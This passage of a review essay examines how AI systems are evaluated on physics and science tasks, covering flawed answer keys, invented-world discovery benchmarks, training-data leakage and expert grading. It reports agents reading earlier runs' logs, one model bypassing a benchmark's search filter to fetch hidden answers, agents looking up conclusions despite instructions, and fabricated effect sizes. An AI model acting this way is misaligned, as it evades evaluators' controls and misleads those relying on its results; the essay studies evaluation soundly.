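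Even these calculations slightly overstate how much the results show, because they assume that the 50 problems are independent, and some are related. GLM lost four marks because of a single sign error. Three other problems involve the same question about different networks of quantum fields, and another two use the same particle collision.

A single run's score also depends partly on chance, since a model can answer the same question differently if asked again. GLM's total changed by five between the tracks, but its mark changed on 17 problems, with 11 gained and six lost. Opus failed one problem with web access because it kept hitting its output limit, but solved it without access. Repeating the runs would reduce this noise, and five runs of Astra would have cost under $600. But repetition can't make up for having few problems, so a test that has to rank the best agents needs more hard ones.

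### When the answer key is wrong

The first scores on research-level tests were much lower. Zhu, Tian and colleagues introduced CritPt in 2025 and reported that the best model, GPT-5, solved about 5% of the full challenges without tools and about 10% with coding tools. When OpenAI introduced FrontierScience at the end of that year, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style questions and 25% on the research tasks. These results come from older models, and the CritPt scores, at least, turned out to depend heavily on how people marked the answers.

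Ansari and colleagues showed this in September 2026, when they re-graded six physics benchmarks. They sorted apparent failures into three categories.

A benchmark error is a fault in a question or its reference answer. One question from the PRISM-Physics benchmark asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed. Another, from Humanity's Last Exam, asks for a ratio of two quantities of the form $1-\cos\theta$. Neither quantity can be negative, so their ratio can't be either, but the reference answer is $-\sqrt2$ instead of the correct $2-\sqrt2$.

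A grader error occurs when the question and reference answer are sound, but the marking program rejects a model's correct answer. For example, the program rejected a four-part answer about a diver slowing down in water that a reviewer found to be identical to the reference answer.

Only a model error is a mistake in the physics. In one question, a projectile explodes in flight, and the model applies a centre-of-mass rule to the fragments' landing points. The rule describes all the fragments at one instant, but they can land at different times.

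On four of the benchmarks, the team reviewed all 250 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong in a separate set of runs. They found that 143 were benchmark errors, 95 were grader errors and 12 (about 5%) were model errors.

That figure depends on judgement. The reviewers were physics PhD students who saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI system. Two of them reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 22 of those disagreements, one reviewer had judged the model to be at fault. Since the final count of model errors is only 12, at least ten of the 22 were decided in the model's favour. Even if all 22 had gone against it, the total would have been at most 34 out of 250, or 14%, and the main finding would still hold.

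After the corrections, the model still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of the 462 questions across the six benchmarks. Sometimes it had everything it needed but answered a slightly different question. For example, when asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, it correctly found 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals. The audit supports the claim that the model does very well on most of the problems in these benchmarks. This is weaker than Sous's view, reported by The News International, that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult.

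### What the re-grading did to the scores

CritPt required a different procedure because its official answers are private and the published results don't show which questions a model got right. Specialists reviewed 56 of its 70 challenges and worked out their own reference answers. They found faults in 21, repaired 19 and dropped two.

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 32.3% on all 70 challenges to 87.5% on the remaining 54 came before any questions were repaired. The model already scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges under the new procedure. Leaving out 14 challenges can't explain the whole rise either, because even if the model had failed all 14, it would have scored about 66% on the full set, twice the published figure. The remaining explanation is the change in evaluation, which includes the new reference answers and the way responses were marked. Without the official answers, outsiders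 can't tell how much each contributed.

Ansari and colleagues report a similar result from a separate audit, in which Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements and its model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. Both the model and the set of corrections were different, so the two figures agree closely partly by coincidence.

Averaged over single attempts, the score on CritPt rose from around 32% to 87.5%. The News International's summary compares the 32% with 94.4%, but 94.4% is a pass@4 score, which counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts is correct.

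Even the averages aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that the team retained. The number of accepted answers fell from about 96 to about 91, so the whole rise in the percentage comes from having fewer questions.

The choice of questions also favoured this particular model, so a high score on the remaining set was likely from the start. All 86 questions that the team removed were among the 98 the model had failed in the separate run. Of the 116 that stayed, the model had already answered 104 acceptably at least once in up to five attempts, and nobody reviewed those 104.

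The team had good reason to remove faulty questions. A question without a correct answer can't measure physics ability, and Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had often solved the intended problem even though the reference answer was wrong. Better marking clearly made a difference on PHYBench, where the average number of accepted answers rose from about 27 of 100 to 78 of 87. But measuring the effect of a correction properly requires scoring the old and new answers on the same retained questions.

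### Checking only where the model disagrees

TheoPhysEval's answer key also had mistakes. At first Astra appeared to have failed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues took these back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and after the corrections Astra's answers were right in every case. Investigating a strong model's disagreements with the key is sensible because errors in the key are easiest to find there, but this misses any error that the model shares with the key.

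If experts recheck an answer key only where a model disagrees with it, they can turn an underestimate of the model's score into an overestimate. Suppose a test has 100 problems and the key is wrong on ten. The model gets 83 of the other 90 right. On the ten, it gets seven right and makes the same mistake as the key on three, so its true score is 90. Under the uncorrected key, the model scores 86, because the seven right answers are marked wrong and the three shared mistakes are marked correct. Rechecking the disagreements fixes the seven but misses the three, so the score rises to 93.

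A contributor and a model may make the same mistake, since both may rely on a published formula that contains an error, and some TheoPhysEval contributors used AI tools to work out their solutions. The checks can also bias comparisons between models, because they correct errors in the answer key where one model disagrees with it but not where a rival does. This probably didn't cause Astra's lead over Opus. The researchers also examined Opus's failures and found a specific cause for each of the three problems: it used the wrong starting data, produced no valid answer, and drew a wrong conclusion about a series.

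The best safeguard is to have a second expert solve every problem before any model attempts it. If that costs too much, evaluators can recheck a random sample of the problems on which the model and the answer key agree, as thoroughly as they recheck the disagreements. The sample has to be reasonably large, because if experts recheck 20 agreements and find no errors, the true error rate among agreements could still be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence). Checkers should also not know which answer came from the model, since a strong model's reputation could influence their verdict.

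Evaluators should also report the score under both the original and corrected answer keys. Chandra and colleagues say that "several" solutions needed correcting but don't give a number, so readers can't work out Astra's original score.

Ansari and colleagues avoided part of the problem on CritPt and a benchmark of condensed matter theory by reviewing every question in their chosen set, whatever the model had answered. They also asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution. However, each question had only one reviewer, who was allowed to use AI tools, so shared mistakes remain possible there too.

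### No human took the test

TheoPhysEval has no human score, only the organisers' estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The contributors solved their own problems, but many could reuse code or calculations from their papers. The problems would be much harder for an expert starting with only the prompt.

That weakens the suggestion that frontier models may have surpassed the best researchers at concrete calculation. It does less to weaken the claim about breadth, which needs no human test because no single physicist has the range to solve 49 of these problems.

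Errors in the answer key give a little accidental evidence about accuracy. On several problems, the expert's submitted solution was wrong and Astra's was right. This isn't a fair comparison, because the experts were supplying unpublished side results for someone else's test, perhaps with less care than they would take over a paper. We also don't know how many of them would have found the mistake with another hour's work.

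Settling the matter would require comparing Astra with the best specialist on that specialist's own kind of problem, with the same tools and a stated time limit. Nobody has done this. Chandra and colleagues use a cautious "may have" in their introduction, but their concluding discussion says that the agents' calculational abilities "now match those of world experts". Their results make that plausible, and the agents are certainly much cheaper, but TheoPhysEval measured only the agents' performance.

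## Tests in which the system must find the theory

Each problem in TheoPhysEval states a theory, and the system must work out one of its consequences. To test whether a system can find the theory, evaluators have to hide it and still be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. They have tried three ways of doing this: inventing a world and choosing its laws, restricting a model to what was known before a famous discovery, and collecting predictions to compare with what other scientists publish later.

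### Albert and its five worlds

*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a set of invented worlds built by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. A language model agent called Albert explores them, taking several roles in turn. As Explorer, it tries out the instruments. As Theorist, it proposes several hypotheses with an experiment for each. As Director, it picks one to test, and as Technician it runs the experiment. Albert repeats the last three roles, condensing the notes when they grow too long, until the Director decides that the theory is complete.

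The five worlds imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a network of causes and effects. Each has about five rules, which differ completely from those on Earth, and three to six simulated instruments. Some instruments change things in the world, some measure, and some do both. Albert must submit its best theory after 24 hours. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from judging how hard they are to discover.

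Gemini and GPT models score each theory by voting on how many of the rules it contains, and people have checked many of the results. Partly correct rules get no credit, and false rules don't lower the score. Each model being tested makes three attempts at each world, and only the best counts.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal relationships. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship but only two chemistry rules. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five rules, and no model found some of the rules. If each world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini at most 16. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the web version of the report, came out in June, so both models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

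Like pass@k, this best-of-three scoring is generous, because it measures how well a system generates theories but not how well it chooses between them. Outside an invented world there is no answer key, so somebody would have to choose which of the three theories to believe. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that agents did not consistently submit the best law among the candidates they had produced.

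Tests that don't penalise wrong guesses have a similar problem. As Rowstron and Chadha point out, a model that finds three rules and invents two false ones may score the same as a model that finds only the three. In a real laboratory, someone would spend months investigating the two false rules.

In early runs, some agents also tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, because old logs are useful evidence. But it meant the attempts were no longer independent, so they now isolate each run.

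### Changing a familiar law

NewtonBench makes invented laws by altering real ones. It has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). One task replaces Newton's law of gravity with

$$F=\frac{G'm_1m_2}{r^{1.5}}.$$

The agent chooses two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the force. Doubling the distance cuts the force to $1/2^{1.5}$, or about 35%, of its original value, instead of the 25% expected under Newton's law. An agent that recites Newton's law therefore gives the wrong answer, and two measurements are enough to show this. Harder tasks use a more complicated equation or embed it in a system of other equations. Both kinds of difficulty have three levels, and every law has three versions, which makes 27 tasks per area.

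*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) tests a discovery system on NewtonBench and scores its answers in two ways. A model judge decides whether the submitted law has the same mathematical form as the hidden one, whatever the values of the constants, and a program measures the prediction error on 5,000 new inputs. The two scores can disagree. An agent that submits $r^{1.45}$ instead of $r^{1.5}$ has the wrong law, but its predictions drift by only 3.5% each time the distance doubles.

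A system cannot recall an invented law from a textbook, and the textbook law is the wrong answer. Memory still helps when the invented law has the same form as the original. For example, a system that has memorised Newton's law can easily try a different power of $r$. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that models that help to build the worlds may build ones that suit models.

These worlds are easier than nature in other ways. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that NewtonBench's solvers already know the relevant variables, whereas physicists had to discover that a body's weight doesn't affect how fast it falls. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery* ran its tests without measurement noise. Simulated experiments return their results almost at once, and the agent can be confident that a compact formula exists because somebody wrote it.

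*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives agents less help. They propose several rounds of experiments on moving particles, see only the raw trajectories, and then submit an explanation in words and a program that implements the law. The strongest of eleven frontier models passed only half the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to uncover a hidden structure. That failure is more informative than a failure to fit a curve, because much of theoretical physics consists of proposing things that nobody has observed directly. The result dates from May 2026, so newer models may do better.

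A good test also needs a control with no new law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) puts the agent in simulated rooms, 14 of which each have one altered law of physics. Another room follows ordinary physics and contains a decorative grey tile that has no effect on motion. If the agent reports a new law there or claims that the tile has an effect, that is a false positive.

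### Making an invented world test synthesis

Finding one hidden law is not yet theory synthesis, but an evaluator could set up an invented world that requires it. Suppose the true force at distance $r$ is

$$F=\frac{k}{r^{1.5}(1+r/L)},$$

where $k$ and $L$ are constants. The agent receives two established laws instead of this formula. One group of imaginary physicists has worked only at distances much shorter than $L$ and found $F=k/r^{1.5}$. Another has worked only at much longer distances and found $F=kL/r^{2.5}$. The task is to find one law that entails both.

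The true formula does this, but so does

$$F=\frac{k}{r^{1.5}\sqrt{1+(r/L)^2}}.$$

Recovering the old results therefore can't show which formula is correct. At $r=L$, the two old laws both give a force of $k/L^{1.5}$. The true formula gives half of that and its rival gives 71%, so one measurement at that distance is enough to distinguish them. The evaluator could give separate marks for recovering both laws, choosing the decisive experiment and finding the final formula. This task would still be much easier than quantum gravity, where the two theories differ on what time is, not just on an exponent.

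### General relativity from a 1911 library

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a test for artificial general intelligence. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as wanting to train a system "only on knowledge available up to 1911" and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) adds that he thinks current systems don't generate hypotheses of this calibre. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives another version, in which the training material stops before 1901 and the target is Einstein's papers of 1905, including special relativity.

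The choice of date greatly affects how much the system must work out for itself. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that a freely falling observer feels no gravity. He had also predicted that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the right amount. A system with that library would be finishing work that Einstein had begun, whereas one with the 1901 library would have to do the early work as well.

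Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models would fail such a test. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he argues that models learn by reducing the gap between predictions and observations, and that in Einstein's day this gap was tiny. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system built to fit data would also have proposed an unseen planet. Zahavy concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but he doubts it could come up with those assumptions.

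Einstein's problem came partly from a contradiction between two theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but under special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. A system could find this contradiction by reading alone, and theory synthesis usually starts from contradictions of this kind.

However, finding the contradiction doesn't determine how to resolve it. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a different theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity and gave Newton's law as an approximation. It turned out to be wrong, because it predicts no bending of starlight. A system that produced Nordström's theory from a 1911 library would have done impressive work but would fail Hassabis's test. Evaluators measuring theory synthesis should give credit for good theories that scientists later rejected.

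### Models that have read only old books

Several teams have trained models on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested whether GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, could imitate the prose of the period. Its imitations were better than a modern model's but less coherent. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model about nine times as large on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Introducing talkie* describes an even larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test because books from the 1920s discuss relativity. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, reports that talkie's makers list Hassabis's question among their research goals, so they evidently consider it open.

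GPT-1900 comes closer to a test of discovery. Its developer trained it on text from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that the developer then rewarded for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and later versions did better. Recognising that an old theory fails is a useful first step, but a score on such a test doesn't show that the model has found a new theory.

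If one of these models failed to derive relativity, we would learn little. The models are small and trained on little text by modern standards, so the failure might come from weak mathematics rather than a lack of creativity. We would learn much more from a success, provided the answer had not leaked. Frontier models are good enough at mathematics, but their training data covers relativity, and nobody knows how to remove that knowledge reliably.

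### How the answer leaks in

A library may give a modern reprint the date of the first edition, or include a recent editor's preface in an old book. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the project's standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", which is why the developer trained another. Even if only 0.01% of a corpus of 54 billion tokens has the wrong date, that is 5.4 million tokens, or roughly 40 books, one of which could be a textbook on relativity.

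Luo and colleagues check for this with 2,344 historical events. A model should know nothing about those that happened after its cutoff. Talkie's makers measured how surprising short descriptions of events were to their model, meaning how low a probability it gave them. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes them as reporting that surprise rises after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s. Such averages can reveal widespread leakage, but one later textbook in the corpus would hardly change them. Searching the corpus for the target theory's vocabulary and asking the model about neighbouring discoveries would be more useful. A model whose training data stop at 1911, for instance, shouldn't know Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom.

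Prompts can leak the answer too. Asking whether gravity might be the curvature of spacetime gives it away, but even asking about Mercury helps, because it reveals which anomaly matters. In 1911 astronomers were also puzzled that the Moon kept straying from its predicted position. They were using the Earth's rotation as a clock, and it turned out to be uneven, so the theory of gravity needed no change to explain the discrepancy. A fair prompt would present both puzzles and ask what to do about each. A model trained only on puzzles that led to new physics may learn to say every time that the old theory is wrong.

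An evaluator who knows the answer can also read it into a model's output. If a model writes that "matter shapes the space around it", someone who has studied general relativity may take this for the theory, although it could be a vague remark. The evaluator may also keep rewording the prompt until something good appears. To prevent this, the evaluator should fix the prompts and the number of attempts beforehand and publish every output. Graders should see the model's proposals mixed with real speculations from the period, without knowing which are which. The best safeguard is to require a calculation, because a grader doesn't need to read a theory generously to check whether it yields Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds of precession per century without being adjusted to fit.

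### Giving the information a piece at a time

Recent papers offer a cheaper way to withhold a discovery, since a model that finished training before publication can't have read them. Lew, Cao and Buehler (2026), in *ProjectionBench*, tested four models on 45 papers found by searching for terms in materials science. Each model predicts a paper's main finding in one sentence, without web access, at three levels of information:

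1. The topic and the research question.
2. The same, plus the null hypothesis, which says that the treatment being tested has no effect.
3. All of this, plus the experimental procedure.

GPT-5 then breaks the prediction and the real finding into separate claims and compares them. The score is close to 1 when the prediction covers the finding's claims and contradicts none of them.

GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70 when given only the topic and question. Lew and colleagues also combine the scores from the three levels into an area under a curve, which can't exceed 2. GPT-5.4 reached 1.56, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 1.44, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 1.33.

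Adding the null hypothesis helped more than adding the procedure, probably because a null hypothesis specifies both the treatment and the outcome the researchers measured. Published experiments usually reject the null hypothesis, so "the treatment has an effect" is a good guess even for someone who knows no materials science. Disclosing information gradually shows how much such a hint helps.

The scores deserve some caution. One paper found that a potash treatment made a plant-fibre composite significantly better than the usual treatment did. GPT-5.4, given all the information, predicted performance "comparable to or slightly better than" that of the usual treatment, but still got full marks. The search also returned some unsuitable papers. Several of the 45 are literature reviews, which have no experiment to predict, and the "mechanical materials" group includes a medical study of patients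 on mechanical ventilation.

### Theories tested against papers that came later

Building a theory requires much more than predicting one finding. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) asked a system called Theorizer to produce theories, then derived predictions from them. They chose AI research as the subject because most of its papers are free to download.

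Theorizer starts from a question, such as how memory affects the performance of language models. It collects up to 100 papers, extracts the relevant results from each and prompts GPT-4.1 for theories that explain them. Each theory has one or more laws, each with the conditions under which it holds and the evidence for it. Another model derives about five predictions from each law. It then searches papers from July to December 2025, after the cutoff, and decides whether each paper supports a prediction, contradicts it or doesn't test it.

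If $s$ papers support a prediction and $c$ contradict it, its predictive precision is

$$P=\frac{s}{s+c}.$$

A prediction with seven supporting papers and one contradicting paper scores 0.875. A law's precision is the average score of its tested predictions. Predictive recall is the share of laws for which at least one paper tests a prediction. The name is a little misleading, because this recall measures how much of a theory later papers tested, not how much of their findings the theory predicted.

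Jansen and colleagues compared theories built from the literature with theories that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory. They also asked for two kinds of theory, one meant to be accurate and the other meant to be novel.

| | Accurate, from memory | Accurate, from literature | Novel, from memory | Novel, from literature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Predictive precision | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Laws with some evidence (recall) | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
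| Predictions with some evidence | 20% | 24% | 1% | 6% |

Reading the literature hardly changed the precision of theories meant to be accurate, although it made the process almost seven times as expensive. It made a large difference to the precision of novel theories, but the figure of 0.34 comes from only 34 laws, since nobody had tested the rest. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reading, because GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, while the literature ran to June 2025 and gave the theories built from papers an extra year of results.

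GPT-4.1's probability estimates were too high for its novel laws and slightly too low for the accurate theories. It gave the novel laws a 67–76% chance of being true, but the later papers supported only 34–61% of the tested predictions. Jansen and colleagues note that researchers often leave negative results unpublished, so the true precision may be lower in all four groups.

Model judges also assessed whether each law was a new unification, meaning that it linked concepts that had been separate. They classified 68% of the accurate laws built from the literature and 92% of the novel ones as new unifications. This means only that the link was absent from the 70 or so papers retrieved for that question, and it may well have appeared in other papers.

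### A vague theory with a perfect record

A system can easily get high precision by making only safe predictions. Suppose that after the cutoff, 20 papers each test whether adding a memory helps an AI agent on a different task. The memory helps on 15 tasks and hurts on five.

One vague theory is that memory tends to help when there is a lot to remember. It gives definite predictions only for the eight tasks with very long documents, where everyone expected memory to help. All eight are correct, so its precision is 100%. A more specific theory is that memory helps when similar problems recur and hurts when old notes go out of date. It gives predictions for all 20 tasks, and 17 are correct (13 of the 15 where memory helped and four of the five where it hurt), so its precision is 85%.

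The vague theory has higher precision than the specific one. Jansen and colleagues' measure of recall doesn't show the vague theory's weakness, because later papers tested every prediction it made. Recall can also be measured as the share of all 20 results that a theory predicted correctly. The vague theory scores 40% on this measure and the specific one scores 85%.

The vague theory also adds nothing to the simplest baseline forecast, which is that memory always helps. That forecast is right about the same eight tasks as the vague theory. On all 20 tasks, the baseline is right 15 times and the specific theory 17 times. The specific theory does better because it correctly predicted four of the tasks where memory hurt, while the baseline predicted none of them.

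The theories written from memory are the closest thing to a baseline in Jansen and colleagues' results, and they reached 0.88 when the goal was accuracy. This suggests that a well-informed model would have made many of the safer predictions without the papers. The gain from 0.34 to 0.61 for novel theories is better evidence that the system learned something from the papers, although the number of laws was small.

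### Predicting experiments, with people for comparison

None of these figures shows how well scientists would have done. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues asked experts and 15 models to predict the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 405 questions come from papers that appeared after March 2025, and the models had no web search. The models were right on 14–26% of the questions and the experts on about 20%.

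Multiple-choice questions with three or four options make up 40% of the test. If each has only one correct option, random guessing on these questions alone would give a score of 10–13% on the whole test. Neither the models nor the experts scored much higher than that.

The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 25.3% and the experts scored 20.2%, but most of the gap comes from chemistry, where the model scored 26.1% and the experts 8.8%. In physics both scored 26.0%. The published percentages would fit a group of 39 experts, including 13 chemists and seven physicists. If the group was that small, a few unusual people could have changed the result considerably.

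The experts were much better than the models at knowing when to trust a prediction. Before checking the answers, the experts and the models rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated infeasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time even when they were very confident. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at judging their own predictions. This skill matters for theory building because a theorist has to know which questions the theory already answers and which need an experiment.

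Models had looked more capable on BrainBench, a test published in 2024 by a team led from University College London. Models and human experts were given pairs of neuroscience abstracts, one genuine and one with altered results, and had to pick the genuine one. Models were right about 81% of the time and experts about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Higher confidence also went with higher accuracy, but the team inferred a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two abstracts rather than asking it for a rating. Choosing between two finished abstracts is also much easier than predicting a result from the experimental set-up.

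A system can also predict well and still be a poor guide to new theories. PreScience, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Chicago, divides research into four forecasting tasks based on about 100,000 papers: who will work together, which earlier papers they will build on, what they will contribute, and how much impact it will have. The UChicago Data Science Institute reports that when the developers combined the four tasks in sequence to simulate a year of AI research, the simulated papers were less diverse and less novel than those written by people. *PreScience* (2026) also mentions GiantsBench, in which a system must produce a later insight from its "parent" papers. This is close to theory synthesis, except that the system does not have to decide which papers belong together.

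## Grading open-ended work with experts, rubrics and model judges

A new theory, a review of conflicting evidence and a finished research paper have no answer key, so somebody has to judge their quality. The grades depend partly on the judge, and a good grading procedure consists mostly of ways to reduce that dependence.

### Setting up the marking

Suppose an evaluator asks several AI systems and several physicists to explain high-temperature superconductivity. Certain copper compounds, called cuprates, conduct electricity without resistance at up to about −140 °C, far above the limit for older superconductors. Physicists still disagree about why. The evaluator could mark the explanations as follows.

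1. Write the rubric before seeing any answers. A rubric is a list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. "Shows insight" is a poor criterion because two graders can read it differently. "Explains why resistance rises in proportion to temperature above the transition" is better. Graders who write the criteria afterwards tend to reward whatever the most impressive answer happened to contain.
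2. Hide who wrote what, and mix the human and AI answers together.
3. Match length and style. Set a word limit, put every answer into one format, and check that the meaning has survived. Otherwise graders may recognise a system by its headings.
4. Give each answer to several graders, who mark it without consulting one another.
5. Report how well the graders agreed before they discussed anything.
6. Settle disagreements by a rule announced in advance, such as averaging marks that are one point apart and calling in a third grader for larger gaps. Without a rule, the most senior grader tends to win.

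For a proposed theory, consistency and the recovery of established results should be compulsory.

### Nine physicists mark six systems

Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues followed much of this procedure for the cuprates in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. A panel of 12 specialists wrote 67 questions and noted what good answers should contain. In one question, they asked for the evidence that a quantum critical point, a change of phase at absolute zero, causes the materials' odd behaviour. The panel listed ten lines of evidence, and even the best answers covered only a few.

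Four of the systems (ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5) could search the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system the team built, drew on a library of 1,726 experimental papers. Nine experts each marked the answers to some of the questions, without knowing which system had written which answer. They gave 2 for good, 1 for acceptable and 0 for bad on four criteria: balance between competing views, completeness, succinctness and supporting evidence. Two experts also marked the images that accompanied some answers.

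NotebookLM ranked first for balance, completeness and evidence. Its lead on balance is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p<0.0002$ against every rival). Its lead over Gemini on completeness is less certain ($p=0.03$), especially as this is one of 20 comparisons between NotebookLM and its rivals. The accounts conflict on succinctness. The preprint reports a marginal advantage for NotebookLM, but *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, a summary by two of the researchers (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), calls it the least succinct.

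Guo and colleagues conclude that a curated library improves the answers. The results for their own system, which used the same library, only partly support this. It apparently scored higher for balance than Perplexity and Claude, but its score for completeness did not differ significantly from that of any of the four web-searching systems. Judging by the p-values, it scored below all of them except Claude for evidence. The team had also helped NotebookLM with balance by instructing it to summarise the major points of view. NotebookLM's answers were probably easy to recognise, since the one on the quantum critical point refers to "the provided sources" and sets out numbered perspectives.

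Rewarding balance is risky. When asked how electrons pair in cuprates, NotebookLM presented an early view as still viable, although later papers in its own library had overturned it. It also cited neutron scattering as evidence, which the panel marked as false because neutron scattering doesn't probe the symmetry of the pairing. A grader from outside the field would probably have given this answer full marks for balance.

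The systems date from December 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The rubric and questions are still useful, but anyone who reuses them should measure how well the graders agree, because Guo and colleagues report no figure for it.

### How many graders are enough

Agreement matters because it determines how much anyone can learn from an average mark. A grader's reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. It is also roughly the correlation to expect between two graders who mark the same pieces independently. If one grader has reliability $r$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ graders:

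$$R_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Suppose one grader's reliability is 0.3, a low but believable figure for judging the promise of research ideas. The average of four graders' scores then has a reliability of $1.2/1.9\approx0.63$. With nine graders it is 0.79 and with ten it is 0.81, so an evaluator who wants 0.8 needs ten graders for every piece of work, more than most subfields of theoretical physics could spare.

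The formula assumes that graders' errors are independent, but graders from the same field share tastes. In the largest study of this kind, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. They preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued an idea's chance of being true above its novelty.

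Shared taste can make graders look far more reliable than they are. Suppose 30% of the variation in a grader's marks comes from quality, 20% from a preference all the graders share, and 50% from individual quirks. Two graders' marks then correlate at 0.5, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives ten graders a reliability of 0.91. But averaging shrinks only the quirks, from 50 parts to five, leaving 30 parts quality, 20 parts shared taste and five parts quirks. Quality accounts for only 55% of the variation in the average mark, and even a thousand graders couldn't raise this above 60%. Evaluators who suspect this kind of bias should recruit graders from rival schools of thought and report each school's marks separately.

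### Marking against a conclusion that experts have written

An evaluator can compare each answer with one that experts have already written, so that experts don't have to mark every answer. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz et al., 2026) does this with SciConBench, a benchmark of about 9,200 medical questions. The questions and reference answers come from Cochrane reviews, in which specialists gather the studies on a treatment, judge their quality and write a short conclusion. Reconciling conflicting evidence in this way is one of the lower grades of synthesis, but it is hard to do well.

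A language model splits the AI system's conclusion and the experts' conclusion into individual facts. Factual precision is the share of the system's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. Factual recall is the share of the experts' facts that the system's conclusion covers. Suppose a system states ten facts, and the review supports six of them and contradicts one. The system's conclusion also covers four of the experts' eight facts. Its precision is $0.6\times0.9=0.54$ and its recall is 0.5. The factual F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.52.

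A system with web access could look up the review, so the researchers built a "clean room", a harness that removes Cochrane pages from the search results, along with anything published after the review and anything whose title contains "Cochrane" or matches a review. It also blocks pages that mention Cochrane or the review's title. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still bypassed the filter by recalling a review's identifier from memory and requesting the article from another database. The team then closed that route.

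On 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended, OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best factual F1, scoring 0.508 with open web access and 0.337 in the clean room. The researchers attribute most of such drops to lost access to the answers, and they saw agents looking up the conclusions even when told not to. Some of the drop may come from lost evidence, since the filter can also remove legitimate papers that mention Cochrane, although a manual check of 150 outputs found little over-filtering. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.411 in the clean room. Princeton University's *SciConBench* dashboard adds newly published reviews every month and keeps a fixed core set for tracking progress on the same questions.

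The researchers also scored the experts' own conclusions as if an agent had submitted them, and got 0.95, but this mostly checks that the scoring works. A second team of specialists answering the same question from scratch would phrase some findings differently and stress others. Nobody has measured how they would score, so 0.337 should not be read as about a third of expert performance. Contradictions are easier to interpret. Depending on the system, between 45% and 84% of the AI-written conclusions contained at least one claim that the review contradicted. In 18 of 20 logs that the team examined, the agent made mistakes when combining the evidence, such as fabricating an effect size or treating very uncertain evidence as firm.

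Two doctors checked the marking. Each fact took them about six minutes, so if a conclusion contains 30 facts, marking one system's 268 conclusions would take about 800 hours. They labelled a small sample instead, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. On whether a review supported a fact, contradicted it or did neither, the two doctors agreed 69% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

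$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$
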